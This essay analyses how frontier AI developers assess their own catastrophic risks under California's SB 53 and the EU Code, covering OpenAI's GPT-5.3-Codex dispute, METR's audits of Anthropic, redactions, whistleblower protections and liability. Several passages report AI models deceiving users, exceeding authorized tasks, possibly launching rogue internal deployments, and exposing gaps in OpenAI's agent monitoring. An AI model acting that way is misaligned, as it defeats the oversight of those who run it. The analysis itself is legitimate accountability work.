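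OpenAI's legal framework covers more than its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework in some respects, but its safeguards are less specific. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the legal framework includes California's much lower figures. The middle of the legal framework's three tiers for cyberattacks closely follows the Preparedness Framework's High threshold but omits the safeguards listed for that threshold. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" measures and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels."

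### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about the form of a limit. For each of the four risks that every signatory must assess, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also explain why its criteria keep the overall risk acceptable, and apply a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests and safeguards. The Code leaves the level of acceptable risk to the company, but the European Commission can object to its choice.

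OpenAI's public summary does not meet all of this. It describes tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor for it after release. The full framework, which the Commission can read, may contain more.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

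In February 2026, OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework became a legal issue. The company had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman described as its first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was more careful in the model's system card, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold but was treating it as High.

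OpenAI did limit access to the model. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use it for everyday programming, but OpenAI held back the full access that would let customers automate it at scale. The company also reserved the riskier cybersecurity uses for vetted professionals.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards its own framework required. Misalignment here includes a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported both sides.

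OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only if a model had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card.

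The framework's table lists the risks of a High model in one column and the safeguards in another. The risk column explains how a model that bypassed its controls could undermine OpenAI's other protections, and it includes the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability." The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI in effect applied the autonomy condition from the risk column to the safeguards.

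Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous. The earlier commentary on the framework had also treated High cybersecurity capability as the trigger for misalignment safeguards. But the wording ties these safeguards to widespread use inside OpenAI, not to public release, so on a literal reading the critics would have to show that OpenAI itself was using the model widely.

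An appendix to the framework counts against OpenAI's interpretation. It lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that it has dealt with the danger from a misaligned model. This suggests that a model's lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, rather than a reason the requirement doesn't apply. The same tests could support either position, but to meet the requirement, OpenAI would have to document its evidence and any remaining risk in a safeguards report.

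OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and on the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

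On the day of the launch, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that models could now "work autonomously for hours or even days." This does not contradict its defense, because a model could program for days and still be unable to carry out a severe attack by itself. But OpenAI was relying on a distinction it couldn't measure directly. It also handled uncertainty differently in the two areas, assuming that the model had crossed the threshold for cybersecurity because it couldn't be sure, but accepting indirect evidence that the model had not crossed the one for autonomy.

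The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI's newer legal framework omits the disputed clause, which avoids the same argument over future models but doesn't settle whether the February release was lawful.

### What each interpretation means for the law

If the critics' approach is correct, a developer must follow its framework as written on the day of release. If the developer meant something else, it has to change the text first. This gives the public a fixed rule to check the developer against, but it also strengthens the incentive to write loose frameworks.

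Under OpenAI's approach, a developer can say what an unclear rule means in the same document that announces the model. Developers need some freedom to do this, because nobody can anticipate every case in a new technology. But by then the developer knows the test results and wants to launch, so it has a strong incentive to choose the less demanding interpretation. This approach would make SB 53 weakest against the developers with the least clear frameworks.

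A court could reduce this incentive by interpreting unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, but SB 53 does not require this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. Since developers may revise their frameworks, OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by adding a sentence about autonomy before the launch.

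### Decisions that cost developers time

OpenAI reached a more serious limit in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an upcoming model. The Preparedness Framework doesn't specify whether a model that might be Critical counts as Critical. But OpenAI writes in its legal framework that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. If it did the same with Astra, it had to halt development unless it had already specified safeguards for the Critical level.

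In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version it had planned to release in October. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

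This is good evidence that an assessment changed a decision, because OpenAI cited the test results as the reason. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have held it back for commercial reasons anyway. Neither of its published frameworks sets a pass mark for alignment tests, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell. The interruption was also brief, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

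Anthropic declared in November that it had met its AI research threshold. It did so in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. A day before the declaration, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

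METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Still, Anthropic did declare the research threshold met, even though the threshold's wording left plenty of room to argue otherwise. The company also had an unusual incentive to be candid, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus.

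On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

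The delay came less than three weeks after Anthropic declared the threshold met, but the timing doesn't prove that crossing the threshold caused the delay. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold leads to ambitious security projects, closer monitoring of internal AI development, alignment assessments and outside review of its risk reports. It leads to a mandatory delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors. Anthropic wanted the extra time for the same kinds of work the policy lists, so the threshold may have influenced the decision without requiring it.

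The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay. The delay could still be worthwhile if the company uses it to build better safeguards, but Anthropic will decide for itself whether those safeguards are good enough to start training in January.

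## Outside checks: whether anyone can test the assessment

Frontier developers choose most of their own tests and limits, so the value of an assessment depends partly on whether anyone outside the company can check it. An outsider can check four things, shown here with the news site's assessment of its tracking cookie:

- An existence check confirms that the document exists. The news site has four completed worksheets on file.
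- A procedure check confirms that the company followed its method. The analyst filled in every row and multiplied the scores correctly.
- A conclusion check tests whether the result is right. Somebody has to find out whether the tracking really poses little risk to readers.
- A practice check compares the document with what the company does. If the site promised to keep the cookie off its health articles, the auditor opens some health articles and looks for it.

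A company can pass one check and fail another. The news site might fully keep its promise about health articles, even though a sound analysis would have removed the cookie from every page. Existence and procedure checks do little against performative compliance, because a company that complies performatively has the right documents. A practice check catches a company that breaks its promises, but someone has to check the conclusion to catch one that promised very little.

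### The cost of checking a conclusion

Balsa argues that collaborative governance saves the regulator much less work than it seems to, even though the company does the analysis and the regulator only audits the result.

An inspector can check a water utility's figures by measuring the arsenic in a sample, but an auditor who doubts the news site's score has nothing to compare it with, because there is no accepted model of how much harm a tracking cookie does. Balsa concludes that the auditor would probably have to redo the whole assessment. The regulator would then be doing the work it had delegated, while knowing less about the site than the site's own staff do.

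Suppose an assessment takes 200 hours to produce and 10 hours to read. A regulator with 2,000 hours can read 200 companies' assessments and learn which ones are incomplete. It could instead redo 10 of them and learn something about whether those 10 are right, but the other 190 companies would get no feedback.

Even the second assessment might not settle the matter. Balsa points out that auditors bring their own values, so a company could fail an audit because its auditor cared more about dignity than its own analyst did. Hiring an outsider to do the first assessment would not fully solve the problem either. Balsa cites an early account by Waters, who thought it unrealistic to expect hired assessors to recommend redesigning a whole project, since clients rarely welcome that advice.

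Balsa's argument about privacy applies only partly to frontier AI, because an outside team can rerun a capability test and compare the scores. A privacy auditor has no comparable test for a loss of dignity. But there is no accepted model for converting capability scores into a probability of catastrophe, so a rating such as "low" is about as hard to audit as a privacy score.

The argument is also limited to the conclusion check. An auditor doesn't need a model of harm to notice a miscounted answer or a public statement that differs from an internal one. METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, has found both in Anthropic's risk reports.

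### A correct conclusion with weak evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support it.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and poorly worded questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." More fundamentally, METR thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

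METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion from the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic had reached the right answer by an argument that didn't establish it. A regulator that checked only the conclusion would have passed the report without learning anything about how the same method might perform on a more dangerous model.

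The review affected the document. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version and published a second review to cover the changes. But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR notes that the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence and says it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

That spring METR also studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a set of agents running without people's knowledge. According to METR's own summary, reposted by Backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could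 decide which nonpublic evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most detailed examination of a single developer ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because one threshold in Anthropic's safety framework depends on AI doubling the pace of progress.

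Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Assessing this single risk at one company took roughly half a year of one person's work, which supports Balsa's point about cost.

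METR's access was unusual but had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more than it had expected, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and time with researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements.

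METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team held this view, but not all of it. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports several estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
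|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence the public can't see | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The interval in the main analysis reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not choices such as which models to include or how to treat task difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. An analyst could therefore have defended 1.1 or 2.9, depending on whether they wanted a reassuring or an alarming number.

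METR also had to judge what caused the acceleration. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the results may not apply to more complex work.

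The choice of baseline matters too. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold as a comparison with the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to its research. METR's baseline is a particular period, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have been relatively slow during part of it. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year in METR's baseline period and 19 points a year afterward, a 1.9-fold increase. If Anthropic had once sustained 13 points a year without much help from AI, the increase would be only about 1.5-fold, well short of its threshold.

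Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra also used the published figures for a rough consistency check. If overall progress has doubled without extra computing power, progress from better algorithms must have sped up perhaps two to three times. In a simple model where researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raised this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

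The agreement is interesting but weak evidence. The staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR gave the polls little weight. Cotra's result also depends heavily on the assumption about labor. If labor counted for a third instead of half, then by the same reasoning it would need to have become 8 to 27 times as productive, even before adjusting for harder ideas.

### The two versions of the August report

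During the assessment, METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and could compare it with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

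METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

The public wording was true, since the best estimate of 1.97 is below 2, and Anthropic had reason to think that even this was too high. But the uncertainty in the estimate was many times larger than the gap of 0.03, and readers of the public report could not know how close the company was to its own limit. The news site's analyst had the same kind of choice between a likelihood of 3 and 4, and an auditor would have struggled to object because the analyst had not recorded their doubts. Anthropic had written its doubts down, and METR could read them.

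This check took much less work than estimating the acceleration independently. METR needed the two documents and some arithmetic, but no model of catastrophic risk. However, it did need the private version, which SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to share with METR.

The correction may also have influenced what Anthropic did next. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5, and five days later Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. But Anthropic had the underlying data all along, so it might have reached the same decision without METR.

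### What the redactions removed

Readers can't check METR's correction in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it.

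METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottleneck details are especially important because METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, and the public can't see the analysis behind that finding.

Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but gave the same reason and added that the details were commercially sensitive. The argument about acceleration is a stronger defense than most companies have for keeping secrets, because if faster AI research is the danger, publishing instructions for it would make the danger worse. It is also convenient, because the details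 are valuable to Anthropic's business and Anthropic decided which ones to remove.

According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but the redactions prevent them from assessing it. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Readers now have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic, although METR, unlike Anthropic, doesn't sell a model.

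One remedy is to give the full evidence to someone who can keep it confidential. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress obtain the unredacted report, by subpoena if necessary. A legislature or regulator could then ask its own experts whether they agreed with METR, without publishing anything a competitor could use.

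Secrecy is less of an obstacle to a practice check, because outsiders can often understand the result without seeing the data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI trying to get around the system that monitors its internal AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of their report, they found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on July 21. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR added that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. No one could have learned this from a framework that promised "appropriate" monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

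### Who pays, who chooses and who can edit

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. It therefore did not risk losing a fee by displeasing a client, which is the most familiar problem in auditing. But it still depended on companies for access, and it noted that criticizing a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

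Anthropic also had some control over what the review covered. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and researching safety. METR had not reached any conclusion on the subject, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result.

Anthropic's control over the text varied between pieces of work. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had been able to edit the summary before METR approved the final wording. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

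| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and the model itself for ten business days | Review and edit it |
| Review of the misalignment section (October) | Only the internal version of the August report | Veto or redact it, though it did neither |
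| Assessment of research acceleration (November) | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Redact anything nonpublic, which removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, for which METR had seen a single document. It made many to the November assessment, for which METR had seen data that rivals would want. Giving the evaluator more access therefore didn't let the public check more. A law that requires deep access but sets no rules on publication might have the same result.

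Anthropic has since promised better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had broken into. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate or own shares in it.

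*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a report for a Ukrainian news site, gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication, and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. These categories are narrower than those for the November assessment, when Anthropic could redact anything nonpublic. But Anthropic might still be able to redact much of what determines the pace of AI research, depending on how it interprets a category like "model architectures."

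Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison a month before Anthropic announced the arrangement, arguing that bank examiners have legal authority, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argued that METR is too small for the task and too close to the people it examines. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

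The objection about authority is hard to answer, because METR can publish a criticism but can't order Anthropic to do anything. Anyone who doubts METR's independence has to explain why it found fault with the February report's evidence, contradicted the emphasis of the August report, and disclosed the redactions. This doesn't prove that social ties never soften its judgments, but one wouldn't expect it from an evaluator that simply approves what it sees.

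Some of the closeness comes from a shortage of people who understand frontier models. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Experts also move easily between roles. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's Office of Emergency Services. Strict rules against conflicts of interest would exclude many of the people best able to do the work, at least until governments train or hire more of them.

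### What the laws provide

California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not require an outside audit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to commission annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. A developer can report that it used no outside assessors and still comply with the law.

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have the state designate private organizations to verify AI models against safety standards. Developers could volunteer for this, and those that passed would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage, which gives them a reason to accept an audit. But a developer that can choose among several verifiers has an incentive to pick a lenient one, which encourages verifiers to be lenient to attract customers. Much would therefore depend on how strictly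 the state supervised the verifiers.

AB 1405 would create a public registry of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, making it easier to identify auditors and find out whether anyone has complained about them. The registry would not require developers to hire an auditor, and enrollment alone is not evidence that an auditor is competent to assess a frontier model.

Under Executive Order N-9-26, which Governor Newsom issued in September, experts' recommendations on independent audits were due in November 2026. The legislature would still have to pass a law before developers had to follow any of them.

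New York's final law contains no audit requirement either. In Illinois the developer commissions the annual audit, so it chooses the auditor. The audit measures the company against its own standards, so it covers procedure and practice. The auditor might discover that a developer had skipped a promised test or had not installed a promised safeguard, but would have no mandate to decide that a "low" rating should have been "high," or that the developer's limit on acceptable risk was too generous.

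The EU goes further in two ways. Companies that sign the Code of Practice's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar in safety to one already assessed or the company looks for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The European Commission can also test a model without the company's agreement, and is the only authority under these laws with an express power to check a conclusion that way.

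The Commission has had that power only since August 2026, and as far as is known, it has mainly asked questions so far. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the internal experiments that caused the incidents. If they are right, the Commission could examine a model the company sells but might have no power over those experiments.

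### Employees as a check

Employees already have the access that outside evaluators must negotiate for. They may know, without redoing the assessment, that a team skipped a test or that a manager changed a rating. They also have more to lose than an evaluator, so their value as a check depends on whether the company can punish them for speaking.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger, and from using contracts or policies to silence them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports, keep whoever made a report informed, and share the reports with their officers and directors.

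SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They do not cover contractors. An engineer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations of law to the government. SB 53 also protects reports only to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a covered role who can investigate or correct the problem, so it does not protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

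SB 53 doesn't prohibit permissive frameworks, and this weakness also limits which reports the act protects. An employee who thinks a company's framework is too weak, but can't point to a specific and substantial danger, may have no protected report to make.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why the choice of recipients could matter. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

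The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how the communication with METR was handled, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts may overlap. A researcher could share more with an evaluator than company policy allowed while sincerely trying to help the evaluator do its work. Outsiders would need to know what information the researchers passed on, what permission they had, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people in other roles. The public statements don't settle any of these points.

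Whichever account is right, employees at other companies may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator. METR's work at Anthropic depended on researchers who were willing to explain what the data meant, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can change that policy. A legislature could give this sharing legal protection by adding developer-invited evaluators to SB 53's list of protected recipients, with rules for handling trade secrets and dangerous technical details.

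## Whether the lesson from privacy carries over to catastrophic risk

Balsa's conclusion about privacy applies to frontier AI only if similar conditions hold there. We can test this by restating the argument without mentioning privacy and comparing each part with what is known about AI developers. Evidence also comes from companies that build aircraft, run oil platforms or operate nuclear reactors. They have assessed their own catastrophic risks for decades, with results ranging from empty paperwork to real improvements.

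### The argument in general form

Balsa does not set the argument out this way or apply it to AI, but it has four premises:

1. The company has less interest in reducing the risk than the public does.
2. The method of assessment leaves the company choices that can change the result.
3. No accepted evidence can show that a particular choice was wrong.
4. No outsider can cheaply check the assessment and punish a bad one.

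The conclusion is that companies will produce compliant documents while their practice stays the same.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the premises. If they hold, a company has a motive and an opportunity for performative compliance, but its engineers may still do honest work because they take pride in it or care about the public. Among many companies over many years, though, it is likely that some assessments will be performative and that outsiders will struggle to tell which. How many depends on how far each of the four premises is true.

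Frontier developers can change the result of a risk assessment because they select their own tests, thresholds and ratings. Accepted evidence covers only part of their work, since an outsider can rerun a capability test but can't reliably convert the score into a probability of catastrophe. Outside checks take a long time and rarely carry a penalty. METR spent eleven weeks on one risk at one developer and had no power to impose penalties. The European Commission has that power but has only begun to ask questions.

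Privacy and frontier AI differ most on the remaining premise, about the company's interest.

### What developers stand to lose

If the news site's tracking raises a reader's insurance premium, the reader pays and the site keeps its advertising revenue. An AI catastrophe could hurt the developer as well as the public. An engineered epidemic could kill its employees and their families, and even a smaller disaster could bankrupt the company or lead governments to close it. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to take the risk seriously that the news site lacks.

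But a company can't lose more money than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and companies that can't fully pay for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may spend too little on making it safe.

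In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p(x)*, and an accident causes a loss of *L*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*. If the company is risk-neutral, must pay for every accident, and has assets *y* smaller than *L*, it will minimize *x + p(x)y* instead. The smaller its assets are compared with the loss, the less care it takes.

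The gap between society's losses and the developer's could be enormous for AI. An article on the legal site Lawfare cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use an AI system to spread a deadlier virus. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and a safeguard would cut the chance of a $16 trillion epidemic from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The safeguard is worth $80 billion to society (0.5 percent of $16 trillion) but only $2.5 billion to the developer (0.5 percent of $500 billion). If it costs $10 billion, the public would want the developer to buy it, but the developer would lose money by doing so.

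This example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose the safeguard costs $4 billion and a court would consider it part of reasonable care. Under strict liability the developer would skip it, because it would reduce the developer's expected payment by only $2.5 billion, from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. Under negligence the developer would buy it, because it would eliminate the entire $5 billion expected payment. Shavell shows that the problem is generally less severe under negligence for this reason.

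US developers already face negligence claims, even without an AI statute. Another Lawfare article points out that their exposure is considerable because everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the people they foreseeably put at risk. But the article also notes that regulations and industry standards can strongly influence what a court considers reasonable. If courts took those standards from developers' own safety frameworks, a loose framework could lower the level of care that courts expect. Something similar happened when judges began to accept employers' anti-discrimination offices as signs of compliance.

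Gabriel Weil, a law professor, regards catastrophic AI risk as a negative externality, a cost that developers impose on others, and argues that liability addresses it directly. But the Institute for Law & AI observes that a harm too large to insure would also lead to a court judgment too large to enforce. It adds that strong liability rules in one country might drive AI development abroad.

Several writers have proposed insurance to close this gap. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses sharing the financial exposure across the industry, which would give companies a reason to monitor one another. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers, make the coverage mandatory, and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate that risk in surveys designed to reward honest answers.

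Any such scheme works only if someone can judge a developer's precautions. In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance leads to proper care if the insurer can observe the company's precautions and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't, a fully insured company takes less care than an uninsured one, which at least has its own assets at stake. An AI insurer would therefore face much the same problem as a regulator reading a risk assessment.

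Competition weakens the incentive further. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a global catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is about 4.9 percent. If one developer stops work, it gives up its revenue, but the chance falls only to about 3.9 percent, so its employees still face most of the danger.

Fear for their own lives does not give executives the same interests as the public, either. An executive who expects great wealth, or hopes to cure diseases, might accept a 1 percent chance of dying. Everyone else would face the same risk, with a much smaller share of the rewards and no say in the decision.

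The conflict of interest is still narrower than in privacy. The news site earns money from the tracking itself, so protecting its readers completely would end that income, whereas no developer earns money from an epidemic. Developers profit from speed and from powerful models, which can make a catastrophe more likely, so they want safety but less of it than the public would choose. They therefore have good reason to want accurate assessments for their own managers. They would be tempted to distort assessments mainly when publishing them, or when an accurate result would prevent a release. The differences between the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report fit this pattern, though one case can't establish it.

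### The Boeing 737 MAX

Balsa remarks that we wouldn't trust a mining company to assess its environmental impact or a chemical plant to decide pollution levels. But governments have often relied on companies to assess dangerous technology, with some supervision. Aircraft are a closer comparison to frontier AI than tracking cookies are, because an accident can kill hundreds of people and severely damage the company responsible.

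Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, describes a 2013 meeting where Boeing employees discussed how to present MCAS. According to an email summarizing the meeting, if Boeing emphasized that the function was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact." The employees decided to call the function MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim,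 an existing function.

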